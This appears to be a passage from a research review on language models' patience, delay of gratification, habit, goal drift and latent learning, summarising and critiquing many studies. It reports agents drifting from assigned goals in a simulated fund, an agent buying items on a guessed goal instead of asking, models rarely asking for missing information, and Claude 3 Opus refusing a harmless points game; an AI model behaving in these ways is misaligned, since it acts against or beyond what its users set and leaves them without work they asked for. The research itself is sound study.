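Early models varied widely in their willingness to wait. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 of them choices between sums of money paid at different times. LLaMA-2-70 tended to prefer smaller, earlier sums, while the chat version of the same model tended to prefer larger, later ones. Further training had evidently changed the model's choices a great deal.

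Giving the model a role in the prompt can also change its choice. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, told GPT-4 that it was a child who could have one candy now or two candies after two hours. It took the one candy as a two-year-old, sometimes waited as a three-year-old, and waited as a five-year-old. It was more willing to wait when the delay was 15 minutes, as the formula predicts. The scenario comes from the marshmallow test, but GPT-4 made only one choice each time and never had to keep waiting.

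*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested whether instructions to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" changed the choices of 12 models. Each model was shown eight pairs of small payments, one sooner and one later, and replied only with the number of the first pair in which it would choose the later payment. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, followed the instructions. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, Llama3-8b gave scattered answers to a single question, and GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. The format may explain some of these failures, since a model that can't reason before answering has to compare eight pairs and report only a number.

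Sensible discounting also has a shape: a longer wait should require a larger premium. In January 2026 Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this by fitting each model's choices with

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the extra delay, r is the premium as a fraction of the sooner amount, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For $20 today or $25 in two weeks, d is 14 and r is 0.25. A longer delay should make waiting less likely, so b₁ should be negative, and a larger premium should make it more likely, so b₂ should be positive.

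Most of the fitted surfaces did not show larger premiums for longer delays. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B's, which showed this pattern whether or not the model reasoned first. Qwen3-4B's surface was reversed: longer delays seemed to require less compensation. A general inability to compare amounts doesn't explain this result, because Qwen3-4B had closely followed expected value when choosing between a gamble and a sure sum. The models were fairly small, however, and stronger ones may do better.

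Some of the pairs could also have been used to test for a preference reversal, because they had the same gap between payments but the earlier payment came today, in two weeks or in four weeks. The fitted formula includes only the gap, so it can't show a reversal.

### How stable are the answers?

A model can look patient on a standard questionnaire but much less patient on other questions. Using a 27-question form, Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated the discount rate k, which is higher for less patient choices, at 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the Claude and Gemini models they tested, well below the human figure. They then varied the amount offered later in each question to find where the Qwen models changed their answer. For Qwen3-4B, this gave a median k of 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire estimate.

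Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-4B's answers more extreme. The search now found a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions. On one of the others, the model took $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week. For those two sums to be worth the same, k would have to be

(620/31 − 1) / 7 ≈ 2.7 per day,

more than 1,000 times the questionnaire's figure. When the later sum was $85, the model had cited "potential inflation" as a reason not to wait the week. No single discount rate can describe these choices.

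In another experiment, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts also gave a deadline, which made the choice a test of planning as well as patience. With a two-year deadline, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. In that case, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, changed its answer every time the experimenters swapped the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, and GPT-5.4 did in 2% of pairs. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was as consistent as these stronger models, at 92%, so its consistency on the easier question didn't carry over to the harder one.

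### Changing time preference inside a model

In June 2026 Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Simple decoding programs distinguished short-term from long-term answers most accurately at layer 26, at 99.2%. But altering the activity there changed the model's preference only weakly, while the same kind of change at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

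In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested whether changing a model's activations affects its choices about money. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations on short-term and long-term answers to questions about planning, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model advised a user whether to take one sum now or another later.

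Without intervention, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average, for the model to be indifferent between them. A strong push toward the short term raised this to 8.34, and an equal push toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random directions of the same strength had smaller and less consistent effects, so just disturbing the model doesn't explain the result. The direction may also represent abstractness, though, because the long-term answers in its training set tended to be more abstract. The strongest pushes were also very large compared with the model's normal activity.

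These interventions show that something inside the model influences its choices between now and later. Each test ended after one answer, so it's unclear whether the model would keep to a choice to wait.

### The marshmallow test in twenty steps

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) required an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow" at each of 20 steps. Each new message included the number of minutes that had passed. Eating earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

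The experimenters varied four parts of the set-up:

- The agent's age was child, adult, senior or unstated.
- Its attitude to sweets was craving, liking, neutral or unstated.
- It either saw what the other agents in its group of six were doing or had no information about them.
- It either had to use a tool for asking itself questions or could choose whether to use it. The tool supplied no new facts about the task.

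This gave 64 combinations with 300 runs each, or 19,200 in total. The agent waited to the end in 75.9% of runs.

That total doesn't show when the other agents gave up, so Manakina and colleagues used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here, "survival" means still waiting. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard is the chance that an agent eats at a given step, if it has waited until then. Survival after several steps is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

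S(t) = (1 − h₀) × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₜ).

Of every 1,000 agents, 125 ate at the first opportunity, a hazard of 12.5%. About 116 of the remaining 875 ate later in the run, an average hazard below 1% per step. Most agents that got past the first step waited to the end.

### Personas, peers and compulsory questions

Manakina and colleagues compared conditions using odds ratios. The odds of eating are the chance of eating divided by the chance of waiting. At any given step, the odds were 66.3 times as high for a child persona as for an adult. If an adult had a 0.1% chance of eating, a comparable child would have a chance of about 6%.

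*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, used the same task with eight models. The table also includes its results. A ratio above 1 means the condition named first made eating more likely.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child vs. adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior vs. adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
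| Liking vs. craving | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral vs. craving | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Attitude unstated vs. craving | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Peers hidden vs. visible | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Questions compulsory vs. optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |

When the prompt gave neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, Gemini waited to the end in nearly every run. Only one in 16 combinations of age and attitude left both out. The overall figure of 75.9% therefore depends heavily on which personas the experimenters included, and is not a reliable measure of the model's general patience.

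Visible peers had little practical effect. Agents waited to the end in 76.3% of runs when they couldn't see the others and 75.4% when they could. Compulsory questions lowered the share slightly more, from 77.6% to 74.1%, and about two-thirds of that difference had already appeared at the first step. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions focus the agent on the temptation. That would resemble the original marshmallow experiments, in which children waited longer when they thought about something else, but the study didn't vary the questions' content.

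### Why the median can't be 14.8

Manakina and colleagues report a median time to eat of about 14.8 steps. But the whole group has no median time to eat, because 75.9% of the agents never ate and a median requires half of them to have eaten.

It can't be the median for the agents that ate, either, because that median is the first step. Of all the agents, 24.1% ate and 12.5% ate at the first step, which is more than half of those that ate.

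The study also gives 14.8 as the restricted mean survival time, the average number of steps waited up to a cutoff. That figure is plausible, since most agents waited the whole time and some stopped immediately. The supposed median may be an average of figures from separate conditions, since the companion study's appendix labels a similar set of numbers "means across cells". Either way, the reported median isn't evidence that a typical agent stops waiting after about 15 minutes.

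### The same task with eight models

The companion study covers 84,540 runs, in which agents ate 14,025 times, or 16.6%. The study reports 17.6%, which doesn't match its own counts. It probably includes the original Gemini runs, because both studies report 15 invalid runs and similar numbers of Gemini agents that ate, so it is only a partial replication. The effect of visible peers disappeared even though nearly a quarter of the runs probably came from the experiment that had found it.

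The effect of a child persona was also much smaller across the eight models, although still large. The models differed in when they ate, which an average across them would hide. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard of eating throughout, Gemini and DeepSeek-3.1 mostly ate early, and the hazard for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small rose a second time near the end.

Bogdanov and colleagues also sorted the agents' explanations for eating. Craving was the most common reason child personas gave (53.8%), whereas senior personas weighed costs and benefits in 63.8% of their explanations. Fatigue accounted for 19.7% of explanations in the last six steps, though nothing in the task could tire a model. The researchers think the models may be reproducing how people write about self-control, or responding to the mention of time in the prompt.

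The explanations are also weak evidence of what caused an agent to eat. When peers were visible, agents cited them in 5% of explanations, yet visibility made no reliable difference to how often agents ate. The study reports that explanations with more reasoning words contained more contradictions, but the correlation was only 0.04. That correlation covers only agents that ate, so it can't show whether reasoning helps an agent wait.

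### What the task measures when waiting is free

The discounting formula gives an agent very little reason to eat. With 20 minutes to go, one marshmallow now is worth more than two later only if

1 > 2 / (1 + 20k),

which requires a k above 0.05 per minute, or 72 per day. That is more than 5,000 times the adult rate for money. Children facing a real sweet may discount much more steeply than adults choosing between sums, but a model has no sweet in front of it.

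Waiting also becomes more attractive with every step, because the larger reward gets closer while the smaller one stays the same. With ten minutes left, k would have to exceed 0.1 per minute for eating immediately to be the better choice. An agent with a fixed discount rate that chose to wait at the start should therefore never eat later, so the late rise in Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small must have some other cause.

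A child may give up because waiting is boring or unpleasant. For the agent, a minute is only a sentence in the next message, and no discomfort builds up between replies. The growing record of the conversation may affect its answers, and so may chance, since the models chose their words partly at random. An agent with a constant 1% chance of answering "eat" would eat in

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of runs without its preferences ever changing. Much of what the task measures may therefore be how reliably a model repeats an answer.

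The personas make eating even harder to interpret. An agent that eats after reading that it is a child who craves sweets may be acting in character. The instructions give it two aims, acting in character and getting more marshmallows, without stating which matters more. The marshmallow test is also famous, so a model may have learned from its training text how a child is supposed to behave in it.

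It is easier to explain why agents without a persona almost always waited, since two marshmallows are better than one and the agent loses nothing by waiting. But an agent could also keep answering "I wait" because its record repeats that answer. Neither marshmallow study included a control like the pile of food that never grows, in which the agent would get one marshmallow whether it ate now or at the end.

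An experimenter could also let an agent that takes the smaller reward of 1 spend the remaining 20 steps on other rewarded work, so that waiting means giving up that work. If each step earns 0.03, leaving immediately earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the agent should wait for the larger reward of 2. If each step earns 0.1, leaving immediately earns 3, so it should leave. An agent that only plays a patient character would wait in both cases.

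## Experiments that change the goal or its value

If an agent acts to get an outcome, making that outcome worthless (lowering U in the earlier notation) should change what the agent does, even though the action still produces the outcome. Replacing the goal is a similar test. Disabling a tool is less direct, because repeated failure eventually weakens habits too.

### Choosing a room after the reward changes

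Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, use a short story to test a change of value. From a lobby, room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50, so room 2 is the better choice. The player then starts directly in room 3, walks to room 5 and finds $100. Back in the lobby, the player should now choose room 1, although the last trip through room 1 earned only $10.

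An agent that has stored only how much each first choice paid will still choose room 2. An agent with a map of the rooms will choose room 1. So will an agent that remembers where each first choice ends up but not the steps in between. *Predictive representations*, a review of such methods, calls this kind of memory a successor representation: a stored prediction of how often the agent will visit each place. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe how an agent can combine these predictions with current rewards:

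V(choice) = Σ M(choice, place) × R(place),

where M is the predicted number of visits, with later visits counting for less, and R is the reward now at that place. Adapting to a new reward therefore doesn't prove that an agent plans step by step. Another version of the story keeps the original rewards but makes room 3 lead to room 6 and room 4 lead to room 5. Room 1 is now the better choice, but an agent relying on its old predictions would still expect room 1 to end at the $10 chest.

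*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a harder version of the task from 13 starting rooms. GPT-4 solved 54% of the original problems and 31% after the text announced new values for two chests, a difference of only three problems. The model is long out of date, and it had solved just one problem with the old values before each change, so it had little chance to form a habit.

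### A devaluation experiment for a language-model agent

A closer equivalent of Adams and Dickinson's rat experiment would first train an agent through the results of its own actions. In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber outlined one:

1. Reward an agent for giving particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make an outcome worthless. Either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment, or tell the agent that it is now worthless.
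3. Present the cues again without feedback, as in the rat test, and count how often the agent still responds.

The experiment compares two explanations of compulsive behavior, weak goal-directed control and unusually strong habits. In an earlier study by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. They also responded more often than healthy people for outcomes that the experimenters had told them were worthless. Either explanation could account for these results. The table shows what each predicts for an agent, and includes an agent with normal goal-directed control for comparison.

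| Test | Normal goal-directed control | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation after brief training | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Devaluation after long training | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Knowledge of what each response earns | Good | Poor | Good |
| Devaluation after the experimenter silences the link from cue to response | Stops | Continues | Stops |

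Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the last row. A model trained on text about habits might reproduce the expected behavior from that text, whereas silencing a link changes the network without changing the text. Silencing a link requires an agent whose habit and goal-directed components the experimenter can tell apart.

No one appears to have published this experiment with a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, and only two of them changed a language model purely through the results of its actions. Those two were about reward tampering and learned helplessness.

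The silent version also poses a practical problem. Suppose the agent has learned to choose "left" to get blue tokens, and the experimenter now gives it blue tokens that no longer bring any reward. Reward training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so if the agent produces no output in this phase, the training has nothing to reinforce. The experimenter could instead let the agent choose directly between blue tokens and green ones that still bring reward. If it learned to take the green ones, this would also confirm that it had registered the blue tokens' loss of value. Experimenters make the same check in rats by offering them the devalued food.

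### Why telling a model differs from letting it find out

An agent told that blue tokens are worthless may stop choosing "left", the action that earned them, because it treats the statement as a request to stop, or because subjects in published accounts of such experiments usually stop. If the tokens lose their value without the agent being told, it has to discover the loss and connect it with an action it learned earlier.

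What people learn can also depend on how they learn it. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed a fear response, measured through the skin, when the face was clearly visible. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only the people who had received a shock or watched someone receive one still responded.

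If experimenters change a goal or its value without telling the agent, the agent may never notice. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that some agents with no language training kept avoiding danger after the experimenters removed the distorted rewards that had taught them to. Avoidance still worked, so the agents never encountered the evidence that would have changed their behavior. An agent that keeps pursuing an outcome after an unannounced change may therefore still want it because it doesn't know that the outcome is now worthless.

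It would help to run both versions, telling the agent that the goal has lost its value in one and letting it discover the loss itself in the other. An agent that stops only after being told can use a description but doesn't apply its own experience to the older action. The experiments on language models described below change the goal through text, so they don't test whether an agent can apply its own experience in this way.

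### Acting without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, removed the stated goal. They took 400 moments from the middle of runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (an online shop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept the rest of the input, including the record of earlier actions. Models could act or ask the user a question. The table shows how often each model acted across ten replies at each moment.

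| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The earlier actions came from a run with a real task, so they contain clues to the goal. Results that look like habit may therefore come from inferring the goal. In one case, the previous action had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that grey must have been the intended color ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought them. The guess was reasonable, although buying on it was risky.

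GPT-5.6-Sol's household results also fit this explanation. It acted 99.7% of the time when the record pointed to a specific next step, such as opening a container after carrying an object to it, but 28.9% of the time when the object or destination was still undecided. In the shop, however, it acted in 89% of replies even when it still had to choose a product option.

In another experiment, agents had a damaged task description from the start, so they had no earlier actions to draw on. Sometimes the damage made little difference. In household tasks, where "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", for example, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 90% of the time without asking any questions, compared with 95% with full descriptions.

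In the science tasks, by contrast, an instruction to use the red box above 150°C and the green box below it was changed to say "the box" in both cases. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84% to 52%, although it could have asked for the missing information. It never asked in 59 of the 62 matched episodes that it solved with the full description but failed with the damaged one. These failures are hard to explain as sensible inference, because the remaining words don't reveal the sorting rule. Across all five models and three environments, the models asked no questions in 82% of episodes with damaged descriptions.

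### Training can make an old action persist

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with a complete new one that made the next recorded action wrong. If the original run selected a blue product, for example, the new task might ask for red. They measured how often seven open-weight models still took the recorded action in 458 such cases during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded responses. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of replies that repeated the recorded action before training, after 20 training steps and after 800.

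| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 6.6 → 21.1% | 0.5 → 2.4 → 10.2% | 10.0 → 10.3 → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 2.1 → 18.9% | 1.0 → 1.0 → 9.1% | 6.3 → 7.2 → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 11.1 → 42.9% | 0.0 → 1.8 → 16.3% | 0.1 → 3.4 → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 14.0 → 55.0% | 2.2 → 8.6 → 33.1% | 4.9 → 1.9 → 22.9% |

The persistence figures before training may be too low, because the scoring counts an unreadable reply as not repeating the old action, and an untrained model may often get the format wrong. However, persistence also rose between steps 20 and 800, when formatting was probably less of a problem, in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment.

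Liu and colleagues suggest that the training examples allow a shortcut. A model can predict a recorded purchase by checking the product against the task, or just by noticing that every option has been selected. Both methods give the right answer as long as the task and the record agree. Consistent with this, the models' attention to the task description generally fell during training, while their attention to the current observation rose. (Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. It is indirect evidence here, because later parts of the input can also carry information about the task.)

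Training a model to restate the task did not solve the problem. One model trained on examples that began with a restatement correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, so it had evidently read the instruction but did not act on it.

The rise with training resembles the effect of long training on rats, but supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy an action regardless of reward. Reinforcement learning is a closer match. After 200 steps of it, Qwen3-4B's persistence had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in the household tasks and from 10.0% to 34.8% in the shop, with a smaller rise in the science tasks. This is the nearest existing result to the brief and long training in Schulz and Scheuber's design, but it is not outcome devaluation, because the experimenters changed the written task and not the value of a learned outcome.

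### A penalty for ignoring the task

To make training depend more on the task, Liu and colleagues added a penalty called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood. It uses the model's prediction error on a recorded response, which is low when the model finds that response likely. The error should be higher if the input contains a different task, so they calculate

ρ = error with a different task / error with the original task.

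They compare this with ρ₀, the same ratio before training, and add a penalty proportional to

max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ).

Suppose the errors are 3 and 2 before training, so ρ₀ is 1.5. If they later fall to 0.6 and 0.5, the model predicts the response better, but ρ drops to 1.2. The response now depends less on the task, and the penalty is log(1.5/1.2) ≈ 0.22 before weighting. If the ratio stays at 1.5 or rises, there is no penalty.

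The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. Two other models gained 5.5 and 3.3 points. Random replacement tasks gave results close to those of ordinary training, so the replacement had to resemble the original. A response to a shopping request is already unlikely under an unrelated request, so comparing the two probably teaches the model little.

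A reinforcement-learning version of the method lowered Qwen3-4B's final persistence in the shop from 34.8% to 28.4%, which is still nearly three times the figure before training.

### Going back to an earlier goal

An agent may also have to put its main goal aside and return to it later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent the main goal of minimizing carbon emissions, but told it to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones it had accumulated.

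They measured goal drift, the tendency to depart from the assigned goal, by comparing each agent with one that had pursued the main goal from the start. If the comparison agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift score for buying was 0.2. A separate score measured failure to sell the old stocks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a buying score of zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, and drifted only slightly in selling. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and they generally had more trouble selling old stocks than buying the right new ones.

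Longer phases put more text between the original instruction and the agent's decision, so the agents might have lost track of the instruction. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their past behavior. The evidence is only suggestive, because an agent that copies nonsense can't trade at all, which also counts as drift.

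*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in seven newer models when they received messages in the simulation urging them to abandon their goal. But many of those models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run. After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others put new money into stocks that fit the main goal but kept the stocks they already held that didn't.

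Menon and colleagues also had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned at length before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

These agents never saw the goal change, because the experimenters edited the original instructions instead of sending a new message. Each agent received a single text in which the instructions asked for low emissions but its own record showed 15 steps of pursuing profit. A rat that learns to dislike its food, by contrast, has experienced the food both before and after the change. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) comes closer to the rat's situation. In its 315 customer-service tasks, the user's goal shifts during the conversation, so the agent can see what came before.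 Of the three models it compares, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest.

### Misreading, inference or habit

An agent that keeps pursuing an old goal may have misunderstood its instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini drifted from its goal when the instructions didn't make clear that the money available to invest included stocks the fund already held. Once they stated this, the model followed the goal consistently. Other models improved little or not at all, so unclear wording explains only some of the failures.

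Asking agents to state their goal helps show whether they have misread it. In Arike and colleagues' hardest condition, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal close to the competing one, so it may have lost track of its assignment. Many agents in Menon and colleagues' tests identified the right goal but still failed to act on it fully, much like the model that put the phone in the drawer.

An agent may also treat the record as evidence of what the user wants. If an assistant has pursued profit for 15 steps without complaint, the instructions may seem incomplete or mistaken. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how to distinguish acceptable adaptation from goal drift as an open problem. An experimenter could test for this inference by telling the agent that the earlier actions came from another worker with a different task. An agent that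 had been inferring its goal from the record should then stop following the record. The experimenter could also give the agent the same task and stocks without the record to check that it understands what to do.

If the agent passes the second check but still follows the old pattern after the explanation, it is more likely to be acting from something like habit. But the fund agents' pattern would still disappear if the record were removed. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models are a closer match for an overtrained rat because their pattern is stored in their weights.

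## Hunger in animals and instructions in models

The agents that managed an investment fund had a goal because someone had typed it into their instructions, whereas a rat in a lever box presses the lever because it is hungry. The food serves several purposes in the experiment that an experimenter has to achieve in other ways when the subject is a language model.

Food gives the rat a reason to act, and the rat learns which action works when a pellet arrives after a press. A pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten. In the earlier notation, learning changes P, the rat's estimate of what an action will produce, while hunger changes U, what that outcome is worth to the rat. An experimenter can lower U by feeding the rat, without changing what it has learned about the lever.

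### Learning a maze without wanting anything in it

Hugh Blodgett in 1929 and Edward Tolman in 1948 showed that rats can learn a maze before they have a reason to use what they learn. Their rats explored mazes without a food reward and seemed to learn little. When food appeared, the rats' performance improved abruptly, so they must already have known much of the layout. Tolman called this latent learning. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty at first and ignored any food and water they passed. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. These rats already had a usable P, and hunger or thirst changed only their U.

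The timing of improvement matters because a rat that improves slowly after food appears may just be learning from the food. *Phasor Agents* (2026), a study of brain-inspired networks, tests for two signs of latent learning. The agent should do well as soon as the reward appears, before any rewarded trial has given it feedback, and it should succeed on routes it never took while exploring.

In February 2026, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues reported latent learning in language models in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on math problems in two phases. Nobody checked the answers in the first phase, and correct answers earned a reward in the second. These models ended up slightly better than models rewarded throughout.

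The first phase was not free of reinforcement, however. In the usual version of this training method, a model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an "advantage",

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four earn the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues instead set the advantage to 1 for every answer, the same value a correct answer gets in this example. This is more like feeding a rat wherever it goes than putting it in a maze with no food.

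The models did improve in this phase, but there is a duller explanation than latent learning. Llama-3.1-8B went from 23% to 64% on a set of grade-school math problems, and it is hard to see how a model could learn that much arithmetic from its own unchecked answers. It may have learned to state its final answer more consistently, so that the scoring program could find it. The prompts for the Qwen models specified a format for the final answer and the prompts for the Llama models did not. Averaged over six tests, the Qwen models gained 2.4 to 3.0 points and the Llama models 4.3 to 12.9. (The study also offers a proof that such training helps, but the proof assumes that the words the training favors are the more useful ones, which is most of what it needs to show.)

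The two-phase models finished an average of 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models rewarded throughout. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, comes mostly from two short competition tests. Judging by their score increments, these tests have 30 and 40 questions, so five questions account for about 2.5 of the 3.1 points. If each phase ran for the 500 training steps the study lists, the two-phase models also had twice as much training.

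Even a larger gain would not match Tolman's result, because his rats didn't show what they had learned until they had a reason to, whereas the models' scores rose before there were any rewards. The models were also trying to answer math questions in both phases, so nothing like hunger changed from one to the other. Xiong and colleagues report each model's best scores, which don't show whether performance jumped when the rewards began.

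Lampinen and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the rat experiment, and their networks mostly failed. They trained small networks from scratch to find objects in mazes, using 15 of the 20 objects in each maze as targets. The network passed the other five many times during training but never had to go to them. When one of those five became the target, the network did much worse than on the familiar targets, whether it had trained by reinforcement learning or by copying good routes. Networks trained on facts failed in a similar way. After learning "Plato taught Aristotle", a network could answer correctly when asked whom Plato taught, but usually not when asked who taught Aristotle, unless the original sentence was in its input.

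Putting the relevant earlier experience back into the input largely solved the problem with facts and helped in the mazes, though the networks still did much worse there than on familiar targets. The experimenters chose which experiences to supply, so the networks didn't have to find them. Even so, a language-model agent might show latent learning about a maze that is still in its record but not about one it encountered only in training. An experimenter could test the first case by letting an agent wander through a text maze that contains food and water, with no task, and then asking it to get water. The request would play the role of thirst without telling the agent where the water is. If the agent took a direct route on its first attempt, it would match the behavior of Tolman's rats.

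### What takes the place of food

Experiments on language models replace food with an instruction, a number, or a training signal. Researchers call both the number and the training signal "reward", so the two are easy to confuse.

| | Why the subject acts | How it learns what works | What changes the outcome's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for a rat | Hunger | Food follows an action | Eating, or going without food |
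| Instruction | Earlier training to follow instructions | From the instruction itself, or from results | A new instruction |
| Number called reward | An instruction to collect it, or the usual meaning of the word | The number follows an action | A new number, or a statement about it |
| Training signal | Tendencies that earlier training produced | Its weights change | A new scoring rule and more training |

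The positive number in CheeseBench does not change the model's weights, and it affects the model's choices because the instructions tell the model to collect reward. A training signal does change the weights, but it need not appear in the model's input. A model trained this way may therefore act in ways that scored well during training without having the score as its goal.

None of the three has an equivalent of the satiety that makes a rat want another pellet less after eating a hundred. A model that has collected a hundred points still has the same instruction as before.

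Relying on instructions also makes both failures and successes harder to interpret. If a rat won't cross a maze for food, the experimenter can offer it the food directly and see whether it eats. A model that won't cross the maze may have misunderstood the instruction, and the best available check is to reword it and run the test again. A large improvement would point to misreading rather than weak pursuit of the goal. A model that does cross the maze may just be obeying. The agents in the marshmallow task that ate early after reading that they craved sweets may also have just been obeying.

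### Points against pain

One way past this problem is to give the model a reason to disobey. Some animals put up with an uncomfortable temperature to get tastier food, but only up to a point, which suggests that they weigh the two against each other. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this idea for nine language models. A model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt included an instruction to maximize points and a warning that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". The pain was described on a scale either from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, choosing 2 brought pleasure. In both experiments, the pain and pleasure existed only as words in the prompt.

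When the prompt described neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs. Four models switched from mostly maximizing points to mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the described intensity was high enough. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each one-step increase on the numerical pain scale multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. The instruction to maximize points never changed, so simple obedience doesn't explain the switch.

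However, the results varied across models and pain scales. GPT-4o switched from pursuing points to avoiding pain on the numerical scale, but not clearly on the verbal one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up points for pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain, and Llama 3.1-405b ignored pain on the verbal scale. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless makes some of them avoid any mention of pain, while training them to be helpful makes them keep pursuing points. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, objecting to "acts involving self-harm or pain".

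Some odd results probably come from models misinterpreting the words for pain. Cohere's model Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". If it had been weighing pain against points, it should have avoided the worst pain most. Keeling and colleagues think it may not have ranked the words in the intended order.

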